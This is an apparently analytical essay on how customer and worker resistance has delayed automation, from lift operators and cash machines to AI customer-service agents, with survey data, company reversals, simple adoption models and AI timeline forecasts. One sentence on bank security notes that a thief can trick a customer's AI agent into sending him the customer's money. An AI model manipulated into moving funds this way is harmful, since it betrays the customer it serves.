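In the 1920s engineers made fast lifts stop level with the floor, and in 1925 a team at Otis, the largest lift maker, designed a system that picked up several passengers going the same way. The system could save owners the operators' wages, which Otis estimated in 1927 at about $4,000 a year for two lifts running day and night. But passengers still had to work the doors, and owners seldom used the system in busy buildings.

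Nichols's *The Evolution of Elevators* dates automatic doors to 1948 and the "first operatorless elevator" to 1950, in a Dallas office building. Nichols works for Otis, and Gray's examples are decades older, so the 1950 lift was presumably the first of the modern, fully automatic kind. Time's *GOODS & SERVICES* reported Otis's claim that its new electronic system made self-service practical in busy offices for the first time. The system cost only 2.5% more to install than lifts with operators.

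Some people in the industry still doubted that lifts could do without operators. In 1950 Joshua Shirley, a construction supervisor at Otis, applied for a patent in which he called lifts without operators impractical for busy offices. His objection was about heavy traffic rather than passengers' fear. Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design* describes his alternative, in which operators would sit at a console on the ground floor, watch each car on television and ask passengers where they wanted to go.

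There is also good evidence that passengers were nervous. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* quotes a 1954 *New Yorker* article, which reported that most lifts going into large new buildings were automatic but would have operators until tenants were "brave enough to do their own button pushing". Westinghouse, another manufacturer, had installed a lift with a recorded voice partly to help people accept self-service. Owners thus kept paying operators because of passengers, not because the lifts needed them. The delay was probably a matter of years in each building, though, since owners were buying automatic lifts expecting people to get used to them.

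The number of operators is also consistent with a delay caused mainly by engineering. U.S. Census Bureau figures show 87,000 operators in 1940, 97,000 in 1950, 77,000 in 1960 and 37,000 in 1970. There were therefore more operators five years after the strike than five years before it, and their number fell once automatic lifts could handle office crowds. Strikes and rising wages may have made owners keener to replace operators, but owners still needed automatic lifts that could do the job.

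The number of lift operators in New York fell from 35,000 in 1950 to 10,000 in 1963, according to their union's president, quoted in Realtime1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963). The Empire State Building was about to spend $2 million on 58 automatic lifts and dismiss 65 of its 100 operators. Its managers expected to recover the cost within five years, which would require savings of about $6,150 a year for each dismissed operator. Some young women were refusing to enter an empty lift because they felt safer in a group. They seem to have been afraid of other passengers rather than the machine. The operator had also been a kind of guard, and some buildings responded by putting cameras in the lifts.

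James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, examined the 271 occupations in the 1950 census and found that only one, the lift operator, had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation, according to Time's *What History Says About the Risk of AI Automating Jobs Away*.

### Cash machines and self-checkout

Banking provides the clearest early case of customers rejecting a machine. In 1961 a New York bank installed an experimental machine called the Bankograph and removed it six months later because few people used it, according to cultureNOW's *1st automated teller machine atm installed*. The bank reportedly said the machine's only users were a few prostitutes and gamblers. However, the Bankograph took deposits but did not dispense cash, so it offered much less than a modern cash machine.

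Three groups in Britain and Sweden launched cash machines within days of each other in 1967 (Batiz-Lazo, 2017). The machines reached the United States in 1969 but became a normal way to bank there only in the early 1980s. Citibank helped by spending more than $100 million, starting in 1977, to install them across New York. In January 1978, a blizzard closed many branches and gave people a reason to try the machines.

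Costs and regulation also affected when banks adopted cash machines. *Behind the Diffusion Curve*, a statistical study of adoption by US banks, found that banks were more likely to adopt the machines in cities with high wages and fast-growing deposits. Adoption was also more likely in states that restricted new branches but allowed cash machines away from bank premises, where a machine could stand in for a branch. The study did not examine customers' attitudes, so it cannot show how much faster banks would have adopted the machines if customers had been keener.

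Self-checkout started in 1986, when the grocery chain Kroger tried it in a store near Atlanta. It accounted for 23% of US grocery transactions in 2019 and 29% in 2020, when the pandemic gave shoppers a reason to avoid cashiers, according to FMI, a trade association for food retailers. Some retailers have since removed machines. Booths, a supermarket chain in northern England, announced in 2023 that it would remove them from all but two of its 28 stores, after customers complained that the machines were slow, unreliable and impersonal. Dollar General, a much larger American chain, removed them from about 12,000 stores in 2024, mainly to reduce losses from theft and unscanned items.

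The Dollar General case shows that customers can slow automation without refusing it. A shopper who scans two steaks as one may be happy with the machine, but the shop loses money when she uses it. The Booths case is closer to real resistance, but Booths promotes itself on personal service and had more to gain than most supermarkets from bringing back cashiers.

Ordering kiosks have spread faster where they bring in extra money. In 2018 McDonald's said it was adding kiosks and other technology to about 1,000 US restaurants every quarter. Its chief executive explained that customers order more when they spend longer looking at the menu. A kiosk that increases orders can pay for itself even if many customers still order at the counter.

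In these four cases, customers seem to have delayed automation by a few years at most, while technical problems and cost account for most of the decades-long delays. The customers' effect looks small partly because historians can usually date when a machine became good enough, but nobody measured how many lift passengers took the stairs instead.

### AI agents so far

A bank can connect an AI agent to its website in weeks, without rewiring a building, and can improve the agent later by changing its underlying model. If equipment was the main obstacle to earlier automation, customer resistance could account for a larger share of the delay this time.

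Gartner's surveys give the best-known figures. They show no statistically significant change in the use of company chatbots since 2022, and 24% of service leaders could show positive returns from AI. The surveys also cover staffing. Gartner surveyed 321 customer-service leaders in the autumn of 2025 and reported the staffing results in several announcements, first in December (Gartner, 2025) and again in April (Gartner, 2026).

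| What service leaders reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Had reduced the number of service staff because of AI | 20% |
| Had stable staffing while handling more customers | 55% |
| Had made, or planned, layoffs because of AI by March 2027 | 31% |
| Were shrinking front-line staff gradually by not replacing people who left | 63% |
| Were hiring for specialised AI jobs | 42% |

The 20% and 31% figures come from the same survey, so the difference between them is not a trend. The 20% covers cuts that had already happened, while the 31% adds planned cuts but counts only layoffs. The 63% who were shrinking their staff are harder to reconcile with the 55% who reported stable staffing, but the 63% probably includes leaders whose reductions had barely begun. All the answers predate the AI agents released in 2026.

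Layoffs are a poor measure of how much a company has automated. Suppose the cardholder's bank has 1,000 service employees and receives 20% more requests than last year. If AI lets it handle them with the same 1,000 people, it has avoided hiring about 200 more, but it would appear in the survey as having stable staffing. More than half of the leaders' companies could be in that position.

The 20% may also include cuts that AI did not make possible. Gartner analyst Kathy Ross said that most recent reductions reflected the wider economy as well as automation (Gartner, 2026). Her colleague Emily Potosky went further, arguing that companies were cutting employees "to fund AI" rather than because AI was ready to do their work (Gartner, 2026). A bank that dismisses 100 people to pay for AI software has, in a sense, reduced staff because of AI, even if the software handles no calls.

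Gartner expects more than half of service organisations to double their technology spending by 2028 without cutting staff by an equivalent amount. It also predicts that half of the companies that blamed AI for staff cuts will rehire people for similar work by 2027, under different job titles. The survey supports these forecasts only indirectly.

### Companies that changed course

The best-known reversal was at Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats in the assistant's first month, doing the work of 700 full-time employees. Klarna reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human staff, and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company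 had put too much weight on cost and ended up with "lower quality". Klarna began recruiting people to work remotely so that customers could always reach a human.

Klarna kept the assistant but changed its mind about offering only AI, and added people for customers who wanted them. In November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 employees, more than before the supposed reversal, and had saved $60 million. Klarna may have added people because customers preferred them, because the assistant gave poor answers, or both. The reason is unclear because Siemiatkowski spoke of quality but did not publish how often the assistant had failed.

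Commonwealth Bank of Australia misjudged demand when it announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 jobs after introducing a voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that it had not properly considered whether it still needed the employees, and let them keep their jobs. It also announced a partnership with OpenAI that month.

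Calls can rise for many reasons, including new customers, a fraud wave or a bot that leaves problems unsolved. The bank did not publish figures on how many callers had asked for a person or hung up, so it is impossible to tell whether its customers rejected the bot or the bank just received more calls than it had forecast. A union willing to challenge the numbers also played a large part, and many companies that cut service jobs do not face such a union.

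In 2021 McDonald's began testing an automated drive-through ordering system with IBM, which it later extended to more than 100 US restaurants. The system got orders wrong, and customers shared videos of it adding bacon to ice cream and hundreds of dollars' worth of chicken nuggets to orders. In June 2024 McDonald's told its restaurants it was ending the trial, but said voice ordering would be part of their future. By then it already had a wider technology agreement with Google.

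Drive-through customers can avoid the machine only by asking for an employee or driving away, but they can also disrupt it with prank orders. Taco Bell, which had installed voice AI at more than 500 restaurants, told *The Wall Street Journal* in August 2025 that it was reconsidering where to use it after glitches, complaints and pranks, including an order for 18,000 cups of water. It was considering relying on employees at busy times, much as buildings in the 1920s brought back lift operators for the rush hour.

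Each of these companies corrected one use of AI and continued with others, so the delay to AI agents as a whole was small. These reversals are also a poor guide to how often customers slow a rollout. They became famous because they were embarrassing, and a company that quietly postpones a chatbot after a bad trial will not make the news.

Other companies have kept using AI agents. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, said in 2025 that AI agents had let his company reduce its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000, and that some of those workers had moved to other jobs. Salesforce sells AI agents, so it has an interest in presenting its own as a success. Alibaba also went ahead with its AI agent despite the lower ratings in its trial.

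### Separating refusal from other causes

Gartner has given two explanations for the slow progress. In its February 2026 announcement about rehiring, Potosky said AI "simply isn't mature enough" to replace employees' expertise, empathy and judgement. In another Gartner announcement in July, Keller said the disappointing results had "less to do with technology limitations" than with a mismatch with customers' expectations.

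The two statements conflict less than they seem to. Potosky was explaining why companies still need people, and Keller was explaining why chatbots have earned so little. The mismatch Keller had in mind was a chatbot that can answer questions but not act. This could be a limit of the technology, but by 2026 the more likely reason was that the company had not connected its chatbot to the systems that hold appointments and accounts. It is sensible for customers to avoid a chatbot that the company has not finished setting up.

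Suppose the cardholder's bank receives 100 requests. Its AI agent can access the systems needed for 60 of them. Customers let it try 30 of those and ask for a person for the other 30. The agent solves 60% of the requests it tries, or 18, far fewer than the bank had hoped.

| What the bank changes | Requests the AI agent solves |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 |
| No customer refuses | 36 |
| The agent solves everything it tries | 30 |
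| The agent has access to every system it needs | 30 |
| All three | 100 |

In this example refusal is the largest single obstacle, but no single change would get even 40 requests solved. The effects multiply, so the three separate gains (18, 12 and 12) add up to only 42 of the 82 missing requests. It would therefore make little sense for the bank to blame customers for an exact percentage of the shortfall.

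The table also assumes that people who refuse the agent have the same kinds of problem as those who don't. If they ask for a person because their disputes are complicated, the agent might solve only a quarter of those disputes, and ending all refusals would raise the total from 18 to about 26 instead of 36. If they refuse because the agent didn't solve their problem last year, the bank should count part of the refusal as a delayed effect of poor resolution.

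To separate these causes, a bank would need to record, for every request, what the customer wanted, whether the agent had the access needed to handle it, whether the customer let it try, and whether she came back with the same problem. Few deployers publish any of this. Gartner's finding that chatbot use has not changed since 2022 does not separate the causes either, because the survey does not show whether the chatbots offered to customers had improved. Customskeptical reluctance would be a good explanation if resolution rates had doubled while use stayed flat, but flat use would be unsurprising if most companies were still running their 2022 software.

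Experiments would help answer the remaining questions. The bank could send a random half of callers with the same type of dispute to the AI agent first, with an easy way to reach a person, and let the other half choose. Comparing the two groups would show whether the agent can help people who would normally avoid it. To measure the effect of poor integration, the bank could connect the agent to its dispute system in one region several months before the others, then check whether the agent resolved more disputes there and whether customers became more willing to use it.

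The effect of the wider economy is harder to remove, since a recession reduces calls, budgets and staff at the same time. Feigenbaum and Gross faced a similar problem because dial telephones spread during the Great Depression. They compared cities before and after the switch to dial with cities that had not yet switched, allowing for city size and differences between states, and found that the switch reduced the number of operators by nearly half. A researcher could measure how many jobs AI agents replaced by making the same comparison between call centres that adopted them at different times. To learn how many more jobs the agents would have replaced if customers had been willing to use them, the researcher would also need to know how often callers at each centre asked for a person before the agent had tried to help.

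## How much could user resistance slow AI agents from here?

Even if a bank knew exactly how many callers refuse its AI agent today, it couldn't tell from that how many will refuse a better one in 2028. The figure also wouldn't measure resistance to AI that never deals with customers. Any estimate of future delay therefore has to separate what AI can do from how widely people use it.

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, divides the path from a discovery to its effects into four stages. Invention produces new AI methods, such as language models. Innovation turns them into products. Adoption happens when a person or company decides to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of adoption, which may require companies, habits and laws to change. A cardholder who insists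 on speaking to a person slows adoption but has no direct effect on invention, so the next model will probably come out whether or not she uses this one.

### Who can refuse

How much a refusal slows adoption depends on who is refusing and what it costs the company.

| Who could refuse | Example | What they can do | What weakens the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers with a rival to turn to | Shoppers at an online store | Buy elsewhere | Rivals may use the same kind of AI agent |
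| Customers without a rival | People claiming Social Security | Ask for a person, hang up or complain | They still need the service |
| Employees | A call-centre worker with an AI assistant | Ignore it or work around it | The employer can require its use |
| Nobody outside the company | AI agents doing research inside an AI laboratory | Nothing directly | No customer takes part |

Shoppers have the most power, but only while some competitor still offers what they want. If every store puts an AI agent in front of its staff, a shopper gains nothing by switching stores. A store that has people answer the phone might then attract her, if enough customers share her preference to pay for the staff.

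When a service has no competitor, users can cause trouble for the deployer but can't take their business elsewhere. If a caller to the Social Security Administration hangs up, the agency has one less call to answer. Her frustration slows automation only if her complaint reaches a politician, a court or a newspaper. Laws on access to a human could give these users more power, although California's law does not cover government agencies.

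Employees can resist quietly. Fortune (2026) cites a claim by WalkMe that 80% of workers at large companies avoid or reject AI tools. WalkMe sells software that helps employees use new applications, so it benefits when employers worry that their staff aren't using them. The 80% may also include workers who have ignored only one tool. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) cites a more informative study by Shao and colleagues, which covered 844 tasks in 104 occupations. For nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human control than experts thought technically necessary. But workers who want more control may still use the AI, especially if their employer makes it part of the job.

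When an AI company has agents write code and run experiments for its next model, customers don't deal with those agents, so they can't slow the work by asking for a human instead. The company's researchers could object, but they chose to work on AI and presumably want the help. Outsiders can still try to slow the work through laws or public pressure.

### A model of customers giving up

For customers who do have a choice, a simple model shows how quickly failures could use up their patience. It relies on Gartner's finding that only 27% would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. Suppose an AI agent fails in a share *f* of contacts, and 73% of the customers it fails never use it again. After one contact, 1 − 0.73*f* of the customers are still willing. After *n* contacts, the share is:

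(1 − 0.73*f*)^*n*

| Share of contacts that fail | Still willing after 1 contact | After 3 contacts | After 10 contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 18% | 0.3% |
| 30% | 78% | 48% | 8% |
| 10% | 93% | 80% | 47% |
| 1% | 99% | 98% | 93% |

An agent that fails one time in ten looks good after three contacts with each user, but after ten contacts it has lost more than half of its users. To keep nearly all of them through ten contacts, it would have to fail about one time in a hundred.

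The formula assumes that everyone is willing at first, that every contact is equally likely to fail, that nobody who gives up comes back, and that people behave as they told Gartner they would. Each assumption affects the result. For example, many of the 73% may have been unwilling before any bad experience. If bad experiences put off only 22 of every 49 willing customers, as other answers in the same survey suggest, 39% would still be willing after three contacts with the worst agent in the table, instead of 18%.

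Customers also bring different problems. Suppose half of the bank's customers have simple requests, which the agent fails to resolve 20% of the time, and the other half have disputes, which it never resolves. The average failure rate is still 60%, but 32% of customers remain willing to use the agent after three contacts, and nearly all of them have simple requests. Among those who still use the agent, the resolution rate has risen from 40% to 78%, so a manager could easily think the software had improved when it hadn't changed.

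In Gartner's own surveys, use of the older chatbots hardly changed after 2022. If they failed 60% of the time and no customer returned after a failure, use should have fallen steadily towards zero. Some customers must have come back, been replaced by new ones or had no alternative, unless most of those who were going to give up had done so by 2022.

Customers who have given up on an agent can return after it improves, but slowly. Suppose the bank's agent has failed 60% of the time over three contacts, leaving 18% of customers willing to use it. The bank then replaces it with one that fails 10% of the time. Before each new contact, a tenth of those who had given up become willing again, because they have heard about the improvement or forgotten their annoyance. The willing share would pass half after nine more contacts, which would take four and a half years for a customer who contacts the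 bank twice a year.

The share would eventually settle at 58%. The general formula is *r* ÷ (*r* + 0.73*f*), where *r* is the share of lapsed customers who become willing again between contacts. Doubling *r* has the same effect as halving *f*, so telling customers about an improvement could matter as much as making another one.

A company can shorten this delay by making the agent a compulsory first step, because customers then find out for themselves that it has improved. Changing a default can have a similar effect. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) points out that almost a year after ChatGPT got "thinking" models, which reason for longer before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Use rose sharply once GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically. Those users may not have known about the better models, and most had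 not refused them. A bank customer whose last three disputes went unresolved is likely to be less forgiving when the bank makes the choice for her.

### How much resistance would survive better performance?

In the model, all reluctance is a reaction to failure, but some people may object to AI in a job however well it performs. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tried to measure both kinds of objection in a 2025 working paper, *Performance or Principle*. They surveyed 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*.

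Each participant read short descriptions of ten occupations and said whether current AI should take over the core tasks. They then answered again, imagining an AI that outperformed people in the job at a much lower cost. A majority supported automating 30% of the occupations with current AI and 58% with the better, cheaper AI.

Friis and Riley also measured what they call moral repugnance, the belief that using AI in a job is inherently wrong however well it works. According to *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026), participants responded to seven statements, including one that the job should stay off-limits to machines however advanced AI becomes. Friis and Riley averaged the answers on a scale from 1 to 7, and classed an occupation as repugnant to automate if the 95% confidence interval for its average was entirely above the midpoint of 4. About 12% of occupations met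 that test.

In *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), clergy scored highest at 5.91, followed by childcare workers at 5.86 and marriage and family therapists at 5.64. Switchboard operators, a category that includes answering services, scored 2.52. If people feel the same about a bank's phone line, very few morally object to an AI agent answering it.

The promise of better performance cut the share of occupations without majority support for automation from 70% to 42%, removing about 40% of the resistance measured this way. If that 42% includes all the occupations that people consider repugnant to automate, then about 30% of all occupations fall in a middle group that lacked majority support but wasn't considered repugnant. Friis and Riley emphasise how much support grew, but this middle group is more than twice the size of the repugnant one. Respondents may have doubted that AI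 would ever be that good at these jobs, or worried about the people who would lose them.

Only about 25 people rated each occupation, so one or two answers could decide whether it had a majority. These errors should partly cancel out across 940 occupations. A bigger limitation for customer service is that participants said what AI *should* do, not what they would use. Someone might support automating call centres in general and still ask for a person about her own $84.

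People also accept AI for some parts of a job but not others. Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications professionals when they did and didn't use generative AI. One academic was comfortable using it to find the key points for a lecture but not to write the whole thing, because the lecture would no longer be her own contribution. Similarly, a customer might let an AI agent find a transaction but want a person to decide whether she was telling the truth about it.

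Between April and July 2026, Wheeler and colleagues asked 289 US adults to each consider nine tasks that an AI agent could do for them, one from each of nine areas of life. Participants were more willing to hand over communication and travel tasks than health or work tasks. They wanted more automation if they trusted the agent, expected to save money or had used AI for the task before. They wanted less if they feared that their lives would become less fulfilling, which a more accurate agent would not change.

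Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work while a person stays involved or has the final say. Among participants who wanted at least some automation, 66% wrote that they wanted the AI to help or work alongside them and 48% that they wanted it to do the task itself; some asked for both. Only 9% explicitly kept the right to review, choose or overrule. This supports the conclusion only modestly, but the question did not ask about control, and some people may have taken it for granted.

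Everyone in the survey had used AI, but 56% of US adults have no recent experience with it, according to an American Customer Satisfaction Index figure cited by Fortune. The survey therefore probably left out many of the most reluctant people.

Even preferences that seem to be matters of principle can change with use. In the 28-day study in which people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day, Shi and colleagues found that preference for AI in personal conversations rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while preference for a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. These conversations are close to the caring work that Friis and Riley's participants most wanted to protect. A shift of about six points in a month is substantial, but most people still preferred a human at the end, and nobody knows whether the trend would continue.

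### Customers who send their own AI agents

A customer who avoids her bank's AI agent may be happy to send one of her own. Besides Meta's Muse, such personal agents now include OpenAI's Dots, which can make purchases for their users. Sending an agent could remove much of the reason for gatekeeper aversion, because if the bank's chatbot fails after 3 minutes, the customer hasn't spent that time herself. If agents also pursue claims that customers would have dropped, the bank will receive more complaints and have another reason to answer them with AI.

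Many companies currently block or restrict these agents. In *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents*, Neely (2026) summarises an October report by The Verge on these restrictions. JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab block agents from customer accounts, citing security. Delta stops them from booking tickets, and Yelp admits only those that pay for its data. American Express has told customers that an agent using their login details may no longer be able to connect, according to Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026).

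Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) reports that some retailers accept shopping agents while others, including Amazon, block them. Walmart welcomes them, but an agent can still fail a test there meant to check that a visitor is human, according to ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch article. Meta, Walmart, the payments company Stripe and others are developing an open standard for how agents deal with businesses.

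*Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) attributes the blocks to security, deliberate exclusion, and software that mistakes agents for scrapers, which are programs that copy websites in bulk. A shared standard could fix the mistakes fairly quickly. Banks have a harder problem, because an agent with a customer's password can do almost anything the customer can, and a thief can trick it into sending him the customer's money.

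Some companies also have a commercial motive to block agents. In *No Shirt, No Shoes, No Service for Bots* (2026), the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz argues that United Airlines and Amazon block them at checkout to protect income from advertising, seat upgrades, insurance and warranties. He puts these extras at 12% to 20% of revenue and 100% to 127% of operating profit. The second range probably compares income from the extras with the profit left after all of the company's costs, so it may overstate how much the companies depend on them.

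Suppose an airline earns $200 from a typical passenger, including $30 for extras, and makes a profit of $25. An AI agent buys the ticket and declines every extra, so the airline gets $170. If the extras cost nothing to provide, the airline's accounts would show a $5 loss on that passenger. But the plane would have flown with or without that passenger, so turning the agent away could cost the airline the whole $170. Blocking agents makes the airline more money only if more than 85% (170 ÷ 200) of their users then book for themselves and buy the usual extras. An airline with no competitor on a route might keep that many customers, but a shop selling the same television as ten others probably would not.

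Meta similarly said that turning away a personal agent means turning away the customer behind it. According to Neely, companies may be negotiating a price for access, or the web may split into sites that admit agents and sites that don't. Yelp's policy fits the first possibility, but the banks' security concerns would be harder to settle with a fee.

Customers may not always gain from sending an agent. Wheeler and colleagues cite negotiation experiments in which people who delegated to weaker models got systematically worse deals. A bank with a better model than a cardholder's could win disputes that it should have lost. But if the bank blocks the cardholder's agent, she has to deal with the phone tree herself and will probably ask for a person, which would take up an employee's time.

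### Where users enter the forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society as much as electricity did, but over decades, even if AI keeps improving. They point out that factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to redesign buildings and reorganise work. Similarly, 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These figures are now old, but people can still have a tool without using it for much of the day.

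User resistance plays a small part in this forecast. It comes under the adoption stage, where Narayanan and Kapoor mostly discuss people learning to use a tool and changing their habits, rather than refusing to use it. They write that user behaviour tends to change slowly but predictably, while reforming institutions is far less certain. They describe a different obstacle in customer service, where mistakes are too serious for companies to easily let agents learn by trial and error on real customers.

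*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), their latest statement of the slow case, gives more weight to public opposition than their earlier work. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but still think that people and organisations will set the pace of change. They also criticise attempts to preserve the status quo for its own sake, such as resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers. On this view, resistance can slow deployment even when it is mistaken.

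Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that many limits on AI lie outside the technology, so an AI that improved its own design could not remove them. Friis and Riley's results suggest that this is only partly true of user resistance, much of which would fade if AI did the job better. Moral objections, laws and distrust of the company could remain.

The fast case appeared on the same day, 10 November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They start from an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI.

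All of the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This means, roughly, AI so capable that an AI company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers but no AI. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

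No method summarised in the update includes customers' willingness to use AI. The forecasters project trends such as the quality of AI's research judgement, how much employees say it speeds them up, and the share of Anthropic's research tasks that it automates. Both milestones also concern what AI could do, so the cardholder's bank might still employ 1,000 people to answer the phone on 1 January 2028 even if the forecast comes true.

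Customers who refuse to use AI agents could slow AI research indirectly by reducing AI companies' revenue, which would leave the companies less to spend on computing. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) used revenue as one way of estimating when AI could replace a company's programmers, and lower revenue would make that estimate later. But people who avoid a bank's chatbot are only a small part of the market for AI, and many other buyers, such as programmers, are keen to use it.

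The two camps disagree more directly about research, and customers' opinions of chatbots have no bearing on that disagreement. Kapoor and colleagues think AI is much better at tasks with checkable answers than at open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers clearly rejected papers written by leading AI agents. Lifland and colleagues rely on evidence that AI is already speeding up a laboratory's work, and AI can do that without being able to write a good paper on its own.

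If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, the bank could soon have an agent that handles disputes better than any employee, but its customers would still remember the old one. Under the assumptions above, half of them would not be willing to try the new agent until about 2032, unless the bank found a faster way to win them back or stopped giving them the choice.
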